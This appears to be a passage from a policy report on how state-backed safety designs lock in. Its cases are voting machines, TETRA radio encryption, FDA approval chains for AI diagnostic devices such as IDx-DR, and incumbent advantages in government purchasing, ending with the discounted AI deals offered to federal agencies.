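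Counties bought new voting equipment quickly. According to Election Data Services' *Almost 55 Million, or One-Third of the Nation's Voters* (2006), places with 63% of registered voters changed their equipment between 2000 and October 2006, the largest such shift in American history. Electronic machines served areas with 66 million registered voters, while scanners that read paper ballots served areas with 84 million, so the paperless design never had the whole market.

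Computer scientists objected to it almost at once. In 2003, researchers from Johns Hopkins and Rice universities examined source code that the manufacturer Diebold had left on a public website, and found its security far below what they expected of ordinary commercial software. In 2006, a Princeton team showed that someone with brief access to a Diebold machine could install a program that changed votes and spread to other machines. In 2007, California's secretary of state commissioned a review of three manufacturers' systems. The review found serious weaknesses in all of them, so she withdrew their approval, then restored it with tight restrictions. An Ohio review reached similar conclusions that year.

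The lack of an independent record mattered even when nobody attacked the machines. In a 2006 race for Congress in Florida, the voting machines in Sarasota County recorded no choice on about 18,000 ballots, and the winning margin was 369 votes. The most likely explanation is a confusing screen, but officials had no independent record of what those voters had wanted. The following year, Florida passed a law to bring back paper ballots.

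Elsewhere the change took much longer, and the figures do not all measure the same thing. Marketplace's *Voting precincts are steadily moving away from paperless machines* (2024) gives shares for 2016 and 2020 from Verified Voting, a nonprofit that tracks equipment, and the Brennan Center, a policy institute. The Pew Research Center's figure for 2016 is higher, at 28%, presumably because it includes electronic machines that also print a paper record. Before the 2024 election, the Brennan Center estimated that nearly 99% of registered voters would live in places where they could vote with a paper record, and that only three states would still use paperless equipment.

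| Year | Share of registered voters | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | About 40% | Places with electronic machines, some of which printed a record |
| 2016 | 22% | Places with electronic machines, often paperless |
| 2020 | 9% | The same |
| 2024 | About 1% | Places still without a paper record |

The Election Assistance Commission's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025) similarly reports that more than 98% of election jurisdictions used equipment with a paper ballot or an auditable paper record in 2024.

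The main obstacle to replacing the machines was money, not coordination, since each county could switch without waiting for the others. Counties had spent their federal grants on their existing machines and expected to use them for ten or fifteen years. Evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 election helped persuade Congress to pay again. Hovland (2026), a member of the Election Assistance Commission, testified that states have used federal security grants since 2018 to replace paperless systems, among other things. Court orders and state bans forced some of the other replacements.

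The federal government therefore paid to bring in a design and paid again to remove it. The companies that sold it fared better. ES&S, one of the largest sellers of paperless machines, became one of the largest sellers of the paper-based equipment that replaced them. Some states also kept touchscreens but added a paper record, without which a recount had been impossible. Ballotpedia's *Voting machines* lists states such as West Virginia and Wisconsin as having electronic machines with a paper printout for November 2026.

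### Secret encryption in police radios

TETRA is a radio standard that European governments and manufacturers developed in the 1990s for police, ambulances and similar services. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued it in 1995. It spread mainly through national networks that governments ordered. Critical Comms' *Critical communications at a crossroads* notes that the networks in Finland, Belgium and the United Kingdom were fully running by the mid-2000s. A private company tried to build a commercial TETRA network across Europe and failed. France, Spain and Switzerland kept a rival French standard, Tetrapol. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* says TETRA is used in over 100 countries and calls it the most widely adopted police radio system outside the United States.

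The standard was public, but only companies that signed a confidentiality agreement could see its four encryption algorithms. TEA1 was for general use around the world, including in pipelines, railways and power grids, and some police forces outside Europe used it too. TEA2 was for European emergency services, and TEA3 was for emergency services elsewhere. Hardly anyone used TEA4.

*All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) was the first thorough public analysis of TETRA. The researchers extracted the algorithms from a radio they had bought. TEA1 took an 80-bit key, but the algorithm reduced it to an effective 32 bits, so an ordinary graphics card could try every possible key in about a minute. They also found faults in the protocol that affected users of the other algorithms. One of the most serious was visible in the published standard, and they suspect that the secrecy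 around TETRA discouraged researchers from looking.

The short key was deliberate. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's TETRA committee, told the journalist Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that export rules would not have allowed anything stronger. A separate ETSI group of cryptographers, some of them government employees, designed the algorithms, and the TETRA project learned of the reduction only when it received them. Manufacturers knew, and an ETSI spokeswoman said they could have advised customers about extra protection, but the customers thought they were buying 80-bit encryption.

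Murgatroyd also suggested that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, in 1998, which is hard to believe. That year the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine found a 56-bit key, and there are about 17 million times as many 56-bit keys as 32-bit ones. A home computer of the time could test around a million DES keys a second. At that speed, trying every effective TEA1 key would have taken about 72 minutes.

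ETSI had begun work on new algorithms in 2019 because the old keys were aging. The researchers told the Dutch government about the faults in December 2021, and the new algorithms, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, came out in October 2022. When the faults became public in July 2023, ETSI (2023) said it knew of no attacks on working networks, though a successful eavesdropper would leave little trace. ETSI at first intended to keep the new algorithms secret too, on what Murgatroyd called a strong recommendation from governments. But by November, after 28 years of secrecy, ETSI (2023) announced that its committee had agreed unanimously to publish all the algorithms that encrypt TETRA's radio link.

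ETSI's *Additional security measures introduced in TETRA standards* (2026) describes the repair so far. The new algorithms have 192-bit keys, and users of TEA1 can move to another algorithm if export rules allow it. But ETSI also reduced the effective key of TEA7 to 56 bits, again for export. Critics of DES called that length too short in 1976.

ETSI had recommended adding end-to-end encryption on top of the radio link for stronger protection. In August 2025, heise online's *Digital public authority radio* reported that the same researchers had examined one such product and found that its key had also been shortened, to an effective 56 bits, apparently for export reasons that nobody had clearly explained to customers. Murgatroyd, who was no longer chair, replied that suppliers and customers choose the algorithm and key between themselves. The researchers also judged one of ETSI's patches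 ineffective.

Changing the algorithm on a working network is difficult. Meijer and colleagues point out that operators must update or replace every radio, that some models will never get an update, and that there is no secure way to make the change in stages. ETSI advises operators to run the old and new algorithms side by side for as short a time as possible, because a weakness in one can expose some traffic that the other protects.

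There seems to be no public count of the users who have left TEA1. Governments are staying with TETRA itself. Denmark has upgraded its national network's core software and extended its contract with Motorola Solutions, which runs the network, until 2034 with an option to 2039, according to Telecompaper's *Motorola Solutions extends Denmark TETRA network contract*. Poland is still building its network, and coverage is now about 70%, according to Telecompaper's *Polish public Tetra network to cover 90% of country's area by end-2027*.

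Some users tighten security after an incident. In October 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a student accused of getting into the high-speed railway's radio system and sending a false alarm that stopped four trains in April, according to Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026). The case concerns access to a radio network and may not involve TEA1. SETN's *男大生駭無線電害高鐵急停* reports that the railway has since renewed the encryption settings for its TETRA identities and added checks on radios that try to register.

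### How long the faults lasted

| Design | In use from | Years to discovery | Years to repair or replacement | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES (short key) | 1977 | 0; 21 until the purpose-built machine | 24 to a successor; 28 to withdrawal | Cheaper computing and an open contest |
| TCAS 7.0 (reversal fault) | 2000 in Europe | Under 1; 2 until the fatal crash | 16 in Europe, 17 worldwide | A collision, then a new mandate |
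| Paperless voting machines | 2002 | 1 | 22 for all but about 1% of voters | State bans, court orders and new federal money |
| TETRA's TEA1 (weakened key) | 1995 | 28; its designers always knew | 27 to new algorithms; users still changing after 31 | Aging keys, then outside researchers |

The table counts from the year each design came into use, and for the voting machines from the law that paid for them.

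Openness helped the public learn of faults much sooner, but it did much less to speed up their removal. DES had a published algorithm and well-informed critics from the start, yet NIST took 24 years to name a successor and 28 to withdraw the short key. For much of that time, however, few attackers could have afforded to exploit it. In the other cases, delays arose because aviation regulators had to agree among themselves, counties had to find the money, and radio operators have to change a whole network at nearly the same time. If a state-favored AI supplier's safeguards have a known weakness, publicity alone probably won't get it fixed.

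Flaws were fixed faster where users could change something without replacing the system. ICAO clarified its rule for pilots within about a year and a half of Überlingen, and banks strengthened DES by applying it three times.

No single supplier got the whole sector in any of these cases. IBM came closest because the government adopted its cipher, but IBM gave up the right to charge for it. MITRE wrote the TCAS logic and sold no equipment. The American voting law favored a type of machine that several companies made. TETRA radios come from Motorola, Damm, Hytera and others, though the operator of a national network, such as Motorola Solutions in Denmark, can hold a favored position within one country for decades. The four cases therefore provide evidence about favored designs, but little about whether a favored company can keep its rivals out. The reactor builders are a better comparison for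 that question.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

These cases can't show that state-backed safety designs usually last or usually have serious faults, because people remember these particular designs for how long they lasted and how serious their faults were.

Suppose governments have backed 100 safety designs, of which 20 lasted and 80 disappeared within a few years. If historians write about nine in ten of the lasting designs but only one in ten of the others, a reader will come across 18 that lasted and 8 that disappeared. Lock-in will seem to happen 69% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

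Some state-backed safety designs are known to have failed. In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with Skipjack, a secret cipher from the NSA, while the government held a copy of every key. A federal standard backed the chip, a single company supplied it, and federal agencies bought thousands of the telephones. Hardly anyone else wanted one, and the program was effectively dead by 1996. Clipper's supplier had received more state favor than any supplier of the four lasting designs. In 1978 ICAO chose a microwave system to replace the radio beams that guide airliners to the runway in bad weather. The FAA dropped its microwave program in 1994 in favor of satellite navigation, and airports still use the old beams. People remember Clipper because it caused a political fight, and a design that failed without one would be much harder to find.

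People also have little reason to investigate a mandated safeguard that works for forty years without an accident, so the lasting designs that attract attention are disproportionately those with faults. TCAS is partly an exception, since it probably prevented far more deaths than its fault caused, but most people outside aviation who have heard of it know it from the Überlingen collision.

Four cases would be too few to generalize from even without these distortions. If half of all state-backed designs lasted, four picked at random would all last one time in sixteen. These four cases are also not independent, because two are ciphers whose key lengths depended on what intelligence agencies and export officials would accept.

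A fair sample would have to start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. One possibility is the US government's numbered series of information processing standards, in which DES was number 46 and AES is number 197. Most people could not name any in between. A researcher could pick out every standard that specified a safeguard, including the forgotten ones, and follow each for the same length of time. Designs still in use at the end, like TETRA, would have to count as unfinished, because nobody yet knows how long they will last. The researcher would also need to record what happened to the supplier, the design and the rule separately. The record should also show who was able to find faults, since a secret design can look safe merely because nobody has examined it.

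The hardest part would be finding a comparison group. Private standards such as the typewriter keyboard have also lasted for decades, so a design's longevity alone does not show that government favor caused it. For each state-backed design, the researcher would need a similar one from the same period that reached the market without government help.

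## Medical devices: what later products inherit from the first one approved

American medical device law comes close to providing the kind of list needed to sample safety designs fairly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records every device it clears for sale, including forgotten ones, and for most of them it also records the earlier device the maker compared it with. Researchers can therefore trace what later devices inherit from the first, and sometimes whether related devices share faults.

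### How one device founds a type

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I, the lowest-risk class, includes eye charts. Class III normally requires premarket approval, the most demanding route to market. A device unlike anything already on sale starts in class III automatically, even if it is harmless.

A company can file a De Novo request asking the FDA to move such a device to a lower class. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the company describes the device's benefits and risks and recommends a class. If it recommends class II, it also proposes special controls, which are requirements specific to that type of device. The FDA checks that no device of the type is already on sale, asks for more data if it needs them, and aims to decide within 150 review days. If it agrees, it issues a regulation for the whole type and publishes a summary of the evidence.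 The first company therefore drafts part of the rule its rivals must follow, though the FDA decides the final version.

The second company has an easier route, named 510(k) after a section of the law. The company picks a predicate, which is an earlier legally marketed device, and shows that its own is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) calls this route "less burdensome". A third company can then use the second company's device as its predicate, and so on. Some of these chains go back to devices sold before May 28, 1976, when the law took effect.

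The condition about different questions could lock in a design. Suppose the triage system with nurse approval went through De Novo first. A rival with a better model and the same nurse approval step would probably pass as equivalent. A rival with no human check would raise a question that the FDA never had to ask about the first system, and might need its own De Novo request. It could still reach the market, but getting there would cost more.

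Small differences can also add up over a long chain of approvals. Suppose the first system catches 95% of heart attacks, and regulators accept each new one if it is at most 2 percentage points worse than its predicate. The fifth successor could catch only 85%. Out of 1,000 heart attacks, it would miss 150 instead of 50, even though every product passed its comparison. Regulators can prevent this by testing each product against confirmed diagnoses as well as against its predicate.

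### IDx-DR and its rivals

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and patients may lose sight before they notice anything wrong. IDx-DR is an AI system that looks for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in photographs of the eye. The FDA authorized it in April 2018. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* describes it as the first authorized device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. The device's output is a recommendation either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months.

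No clinician reads the photographs, so the system relies on other safeguards, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes. The software gives no result if the photographs are too poor. It works with only one model of camera, and only for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. In the trial, the staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye before and had a four-hour training course. The system carries warnings to clinics not to rely on it for other eye diseases. A protocol sets out which software changes are big enough to need a new submission to the FDA.

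IDx enrolled 900 patients at 10 primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of expert graders. The software detected 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, including everyone whose disease was beyond a certain severity. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. The graders had no complete reading for another 35 patients. If all 35 had more than mild retinopathy, sensitivity could have been as low as 80.7%, below the trial's target of 85%.

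The special controls, printed in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, closely match this application. Every later product of the type needs clinical performance data, a training program, a test of whether the training works, a protocol for software changes, and warnings much like those on IDx-DR. As with the two prescription agreements in Utah, the match doesn't show who chose the terms.

The controls are also fairly loose. They set no minimum accuracy and don't specify the camera or the number of photographs. They don't require anyone to measure accuracy once clinics are using the product, although its maker, like all device makers, must report harm to patients.

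| Product | Date | Predicate | Main differences from IDx-DR in 2018 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | April 2018 | None | | 87% | 90% |
| EyeArt | August 2020 | IDx-DR | Other cameras; separate alert for sight-threatening disease | 93–100% | 85–92% |
| AEYE-DS | November 2022 | IDx-DR | Can work from one photograph per eye | 93% | 91% |
| AEYE-DS, handheld | April 2024 | AEYE-DS | Also works with a handheld camera | 92–93% | 89–94% |
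| iPredict-DR | July 2026 | IDx-DR | Another camera; at most half an hour of training | 86% | 92% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the trials had different patients. EyeArt's figures are also per eye instead of per person, and they vary between patient groups. iPredict-DR's trial counted a patient as ill if the graders could not read the reference images, which may have lowered the product's measured sensitivity.

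Innolitics' *EyeArt* says that Eyenuk, EyeArt's maker, designed its trial for a De Novo request because no predicate existed when the trial began. IDx received authorization first, so Eyenuk used the 510(k) route instead. The FDA accepted that EyeArt's extra alert did not change the product's intended use.

Rivals could also negotiate some of the details. IDx's trial had to show at least 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, while Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* gives goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. AEYE then used its own product as the predicate for the handheld version (FDA, 2024), so the handheld version was linked to IDx-DR indirectly, through AEYE's earlier product.

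The latest device to be cleared, iPredict-DR, retains much of the design of the first, IDx-DR. FDA (2026) includes the maker's feature-by-feature comparison of the two. Both send two photographs of each eye to a server and return one of the same three outputs, and their intended uses are worded identically. The maker says that it evaluated iPredict-DR by "the same methods" as the predicate. Each company built its own model, so the products may not miss the same cases. But all the companies define illness on the same grading scale, so every trial would miss whatever the scale misses. IDx and Eyenuk also used the same reading center to apply the scale.

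IDx had the only authorized product of this type for almost 28 months. By July 2026, Innolitics' *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* listed eight authorizations held by four companies. IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, still sells its system, renamed LumineticsCore.

Payment rules have not excluded rivals either. Since January 2021, American clinics have been able to bill for this kind of screening under code 92229, which is not tied to one company. Digital Diagnostics welcomed a national Medicare rate for the code starting in 2022, and Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR* reports that clinics can use the same code for AEYE-DS. Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy* describes researchers who tracked the code in a database of more than 107 million patients. Because companies share the code, such a study can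 measure how fast AI screening spreads, but not which company's product the clinics bought.

By the lock-in test, the supplier has lost its monopoly and parts of the design have changed, but the rule remains. A rival that supplies data can sell a different camera setup or add an output, but to drop the training program it would need a change in the regulation or a separate De Novo request.

### Going first as a burden

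The first company to seek approval for a new kind of device has to find out what the FDA will accept, and the next one can read the answer in a public summary. Stern (2017) found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* that the pioneer in each new category of high-risk device spent about 34% longer, or 7.2 months more, in the approval process than the first follower. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

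Technological novelty explained little of the delay. Approval times fell considerably once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that pioneers wait mainly because nobody has settled what they must prove. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they can't afford the wait.

This is close to the opposite of the head start in Arthur's model. Each approval makes the next one easier for anyone who builds the same type of device, including the pioneer's competitors. The pioneer may therefore lose its lead even as its design becomes harder to depart from. In Arthur's terms, the design is unsponsored, like IBM's cipher after IBM gave up its royalties.

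Stern's devices went through premarket approval, so the 34% may not apply to De Novo requests. By the official dates, IDx-DR doesn't fit the pattern, since the FDA took 89 days to authorize it but 220 days to clear iPredict-DR eight years later. Those counts start when the FDA receives an application, so they leave out any time a pioneer spends beforehand working out with officials what its trial should measure.

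### Predicates that contained no AI

De Novo requests are rare among AI devices. George Siontis and colleagues reviewed all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 and found that 877 had come through 510(k) and 22 through De Novo (Hayes, *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, 2025). The total has since passed 1,200, with 96% through 510(k) (Kim, *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, 2026). The FDA authorized 18 AI devices in 2016 and 235 in 2024.

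Most AI devices therefore inherit their requirements from an older device, often one without AI. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third originated from devices without AI. In haematology and radiology, the last predicate with an AI component sometimes dated from 2001. The AI's task also changed often along the chain of predicates, especially in radiology, and they consider this a safety concern.

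In a hypothetical example, a program that displays a lung scan serves as the predicate for one that measures a spot the radiologist has marked, which then serves as the predicate for one that finds the spots itself. Each step is small, but the safeguard that made the first program acceptable was the radiologist's attention to the whole scan, and a radiologist using the third may look only at the spots the software finds.

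A chain of predicates can therefore pass on gaps as well as requirements. The special controls for IDx-DR cover training, image quality and software changes because the FDA wrote them for an AI product. A predicate that predates AI comes with no such list, although reviewers can ask for more. A De Novo request is one way to avoid relying on an old chain. Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, argued in Today's Medical Developments' *FDA proposes improvements to the De Novo pathway* that this route creates new predicates that can reflect modern standards.

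Kim goes further, arguing that substantial equivalence is fundamentally incompatible with machine learning. He describes 510(k) as a pathway designed to remove requirements for safety and efficacy testing. The eye-screening products are a counterexample, because every new company in the table had to run its own clinical study. But they may be unusual, since in the review by Siontis and colleagues, companies reported a clinical performance study for only 56% of AI devices and said they had not done one for almost a quarter.

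### When the predicate has a recall

Two studies published in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2023 found that devices with recalled predicates are more likely to be recalled themselves, as would be expected if faults pass from predicate to successor. Medtech Insight's *Recall Chances Higher For 510(k) Devices With Recalled Predicates, Studies Show* reports that both studies describe this as a safety concern about 510(k).

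Kadakia and colleagues, in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied 156 devices that had class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. A class I recall is the most serious kind, for faults that could well injure or kill someone. (Class I devices, by contrast, are the lowest-risk kind.) They identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 devices (44%) had a predicate with a class I recall of its own. The law allows companies to use such predicates.

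Of the 156 devices, 104 had themselves served as predicates, for a total of 265 later devices. Predicates with a class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched predicates without one to lead to a device with a class I recall. The plausible range was wide, from 3.6 to 11.4 times.

The other study, by Everhart and colleagues, followed tens of thousands of devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, and also found that devices were more likely to be recalled if their predicates had recalls. It covers far more devices than the first study, and most of them are much less dangerous, so it is better evidence that the pattern is general.

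Neither study shows that the successor had the same fault as its predicate. Some kinds of device are riskier than others. The predicate for an infusion pump is usually another pump, and pumps have more serious recalls than bandages do. Matching can reduce this problem, but only for the characteristics that researchers can match. A company also often uses its own older product as the predicate, as AEYE did. If its manufacturing is poor, both products may have recalls even if their shared design is sound.

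A common objection is that recalls reflect how carefully companies and regulators look for faults. A company that has just found a dangerous fault will check its related products, and so will regulators. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies start most recalls voluntarily. A company that never looks for faults can therefore have no recalls on its record.

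Vigilance could explain part of the difference, but it would have to be extreme to explain all of it. Suppose both groups of devices had the same number of serious faults, and every such fault in the successors of recalled predicates led to a recall. For the other group to have 6.4 times fewer recalls, about 84% of its serious faults would have to never lead to a recall. Even at 3.6 times, the bottom of the plausible range, the figure would be 72%. Some faults do go unnoticed for years, but it seems unlikely that so many of the most serious ones would be missed.

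A recalled predicate is best read as a warning sign that a regulator could act on without knowing whether the cause is the design, the maker or the kind of device. The FDA proposed guidance on choosing predicates in 2023 but had not finalized it when MedTech Dive reported on AI recalls two years later.

These results also provide little evidence about lock-in by one company, because the studies count devices and recalls, not market shares. A fault could spread throughout a highly competitive market if a dozen competitors used the same faulty predicate.

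### Early recalls of AI devices

The broadest figures on AI devices come from Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found that 60 of them (6.3%) were involved in a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share an earlier study found for 510(k) devices in general.

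That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The number of AI devices has grown so quickly that many in the sample were new, and a device cleared in early 2024 could not yet have had a recall in its second year. A better measure, which takes this into account, is the share of devices that reach each age without a recall. That share was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The risk was still highest in the first year, when about 3.4% of devices had their first recall, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

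Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Large companies may also have more recalls because they have more units in use and more staff looking for faults. One of the researchers, Tinglong Dai, has worked without payment on several studies with Digital Diagnostics, which ran a clinical trial before launch and might benefit if its rivals had to do the same.

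The study didn't cover predicates, so it can't show whether these faults were inherited. Not all of them were faults in the AI, either. The list includes scanners and other equipment that contain some AI, and 27 of the recalls were for physical or biochemical hazards. Muehlematter and colleagues found that only a few recalls might have affected the AI components of the devices they studied.

Chen, Teng and colleagues found that companies attributed half of the recalls of AI devices to device design or software design. If a product inherits a fault from its predicate, it is more likely to be a design fault than a packing mistake. Comparing the cause of each device's recall with the cause of its predicate's recall would test inheritance much more directly than counting recalls does.

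Early recalls also give some support to the case for old predicates. After clinics have used a device for ten years, its faults have had time to appear, and a new company can learn from them. This is a good argument when the new device does the same job in much the same way. It is weaker for AI devices whose predicates had no AI, since a ten-year record of displaying scans is little evidence of how well new software interprets them.

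### Changes agreed in advance

Software makers want to update their products far more often than makers of artificial hips do. Under the usual rules, a change that could significantly affect safety needs a new 510(k). Digital Diagnostics obtained clearances for further versions of IDx-DR in 2021 and 2022.

A predetermined change control plan relaxes this. The company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Such plans let a product move away from its original design and should make some repairs faster, which would help with the kind of slow correction seen with aircraft collision warnings and police radios. But reviewers see less of each new version before it reaches patients. Kim objects to the wider shift from testing before sale to monitoring afterwards, because he doubts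 that the FDA monitors well enough.

Predetermined change control plans make a product less dependent on its own earlier versions more than they make a newcomer less dependent on the first product. The plans can also become part of what newcomers inherit, since eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* defines a type of device partly by its having one. Because the FDA approves a plan for a particular product, an established company can keep updating its product under its plan while a new rival is still proving equivalence to the older version.

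## Studies of incumbents' advantages in government purchasing

The FDA's records show which older device a company compared its own with, but not whether hospitals keep buying from the same company. Government purchasing records do show repeat purchases, and economists have used them to measure how often American agencies bought their next computer from the same vendor, and how much Chinese facial recognition companies gained from the data that came with police contracts.

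### Mainframe computers in federal offices

In the 1970s, software written for one vendor's mainframe usually would not run on another's, so an office that changed vendors had to convert its programs and retrain its staff. *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement* (Greenstein, 1990) reconstructed federal purchases from 1972 to 1983 by comparing the government's equipment inventories from year to year.

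Honeywell won 84% of the next orders from offices that had only its systems. The equivalent figures were 73% for Univac, 60% for Burroughs, 56% for IBM and 46% for Control Data. IBM's figure is surprisingly low, given that about 90% of its customers stayed with it in surveys of private companies, a higher share than for any other vendor.

An office that needs very large machines may buy from Control Data twice because Control Data is good at making them, so repeat orders alone don't prove that a vendor gains anything from already being there. To allow for this, Greenstein built a statistical model of 559 purchases from the five vendors. In the model, each vendor's chances of being chosen could vary with the size of the machine, the kind of work it did and the part of government that bought it. Even so, a vendor's earlier presence raised its chances considerably.

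IBM's product history allowed a sharper test. Its 1400 series, from the early 1960s, was not very compatible with its later 360 and 370 machines, so an office with a 1400 faced much of the conversion work even if it stayed with IBM. If offices returned to IBM only because they liked the company, the model they owned should have made little difference.

It made a large difference. The table applies Greenstein's estimates to an invented office where each of the five vendors would otherwise have a 20% chance and the newest machine is two and a half years old.

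| What the office already has | Chance that the same vendor wins the next order |
|---|---|
| A system from a vendor other than IBM | 73% |
| An IBM 360 or 370 | 67% |
| Only older IBM machines | 16% |

IBM's existing customers were about as free to choose another vendor as buyers who had never owned an IBM system. Many people in federal computing believed that the powerful congressman Jack Brooks was holding up purchases from IBM, but Greenstein thinks incompatibility probably mattered more. The journal version, Greenstein (1993), also finds that incumbency and compatibility influenced the choice of vendor.

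The test doesn't fully separate switching costs from satisfaction. Offices that had moved to a 360 may have been the ones that liked IBM, and Greenstein says no estimate of this kind can rule that out. Some of the rise from 20% to 73% may therefore reflect satisfaction with IBM.

The amount an office had spent with a vendor made little difference once the vendor had a system there. Greenstein suggests that most switching costs may be one-time, such as setting up an operating system and training staff. If AI is similar, a modest first contract could give a supplier much of the advantage of a large one.

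The IBM result also suggests why a supplier might keep an old safety design. If the first triage company replaced nurse approval with a design that required new training and procedures, its hospitals would have less reason to stay with the company. The company could protect its position by making each new version fit the way nurses already work, even if a different design would be safer.

A government can also change how much an incumbent gains from switching costs. In the late 1970s, agencies complained that the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees much federal purchasing, ignored conversion costs when it compared bids. Cabral and Greenstein (1989), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, did not find the arguments for counting these costs sufficient.

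Suppose an incumbent can supply a system for $90 million, a rival can supply one for $95 million, and converting to the rival's system would cost the agency $20 million. If the agency adds the conversion cost to the rival's bid, the incumbent can ask for almost $115 million and still win. If the agency ignores that cost, the incumbent has to bid below $95 million. But if the rival could supply its system for $85 million, ignoring the conversion cost would let the rival win at just under $90 million, and the agency would pay almost $110 million in total. If the agency had counted the conversion cost, it would have paid the incumbent just under $105 million.

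### Police cameras and commercial software

Facial recognition software needs many pictures of faces, and Chinese police forces have far more of them than private companies do. A company that analyzes street video for the police can train an algorithm on that video, then adapt it to track shoppers in a store.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, measured how much access to government data helps companies. They matched 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies with government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and with the official register of new software. They called a company's first public security contract "data-rich" if the area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. Every company in the main comparison had a public security contract, so the comparison mostly removes the benefits of money,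 prestige and connections that any such contract brings.

Three years after their first contract, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products (plausible range 0.8 to 2.9) than companies with data-scarce ones, relative to what each had produced before. That is an increase of about 20% over their earlier output. They also released 2.9 more products for government, so the extra work for police did not crowd out their commercial work.

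The companies with data-rich contracts were older, had more capital and had already written more software. But they had not been pulling ahead before the contracts, and adjusting for these differences barely changed the result. The program that sorted products by customer was right only about 72% of the time in tests, so it may have counted some police software as commercial, but stricter sorting gave similar results.

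Data was probably not the main benefit of winning a contract. Companies with data-scarce contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years. If contracts caused all of this growth, the extra data accounts for only about a quarter of the increase after a data-rich contract. Some of the growth may have happened without the contracts, since governments tend to hire companies that are doing well.

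The study also measures the number of products rather than market share, so it cannot show that other companies lost customers. Because hundreds of companies received data-rich contracts, the study is good evidence of a head start but only weak evidence of lock-in by a single supplier.

### Why data is a different advantage

A switching cost helps a supplier keep existing customers, but data can help it win new ones. If the health service gives its triage company ten years of calls and each patient's outcome, a private hospital might buy the company's system because it misses fewer heart attacks. If the health service later changes supplier, the company loses the contract but may keep the model it trained on those calls.

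Switching costs and data advantages also have different remedies. In *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, Eyre proposes that agencies use several cloud providers and ban fees for moving data out, which would make it easier to leave a provider. For data, Eyre would let a supplier use government records only for the product the agency is paying for, and would publish data from publicly funded systems where possible. A government can also give the same records to several companies, because using records doesn't use them up. This would remove the first supplier's data advantage without any hospital changing systems.

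Sharing call records may be better for safety than banning every company from training on them. A rival would need records of calls that went wrong to build and test a different safeguard. A ban would treat companies equally but could make every triage system worse. The drawback of sharing is that more companies would hold patients' medical histories.

More Chinese companies bid for data-rich contracts, and they offered lower prices, which suggests that they expected the data to be worth money later. A company may also offer a government a low price in the hope that government staff will get used to the product.

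### AI for a dollar

In August 2025, GSA announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide AI tools to federal agencies for $1 each. These deals are part of OneGov, a program in which GSA negotiates prices for the whole government. Google later charged 47 cents. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, warned that such prices would encourage faster adoption and leave agencies dependent on a few companies.

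All three offers have since come up for renewal.

| Supplier | Introductory price | Latest terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency, to September 30, 2026 | 50% off token-based use, to December 31, 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1, extended to October 31, 2026 | 40% off token-based use |
| Google | $0.47 per agency, extended to November 15, 2026 | Same offer extended again, to February 28, 2027 |

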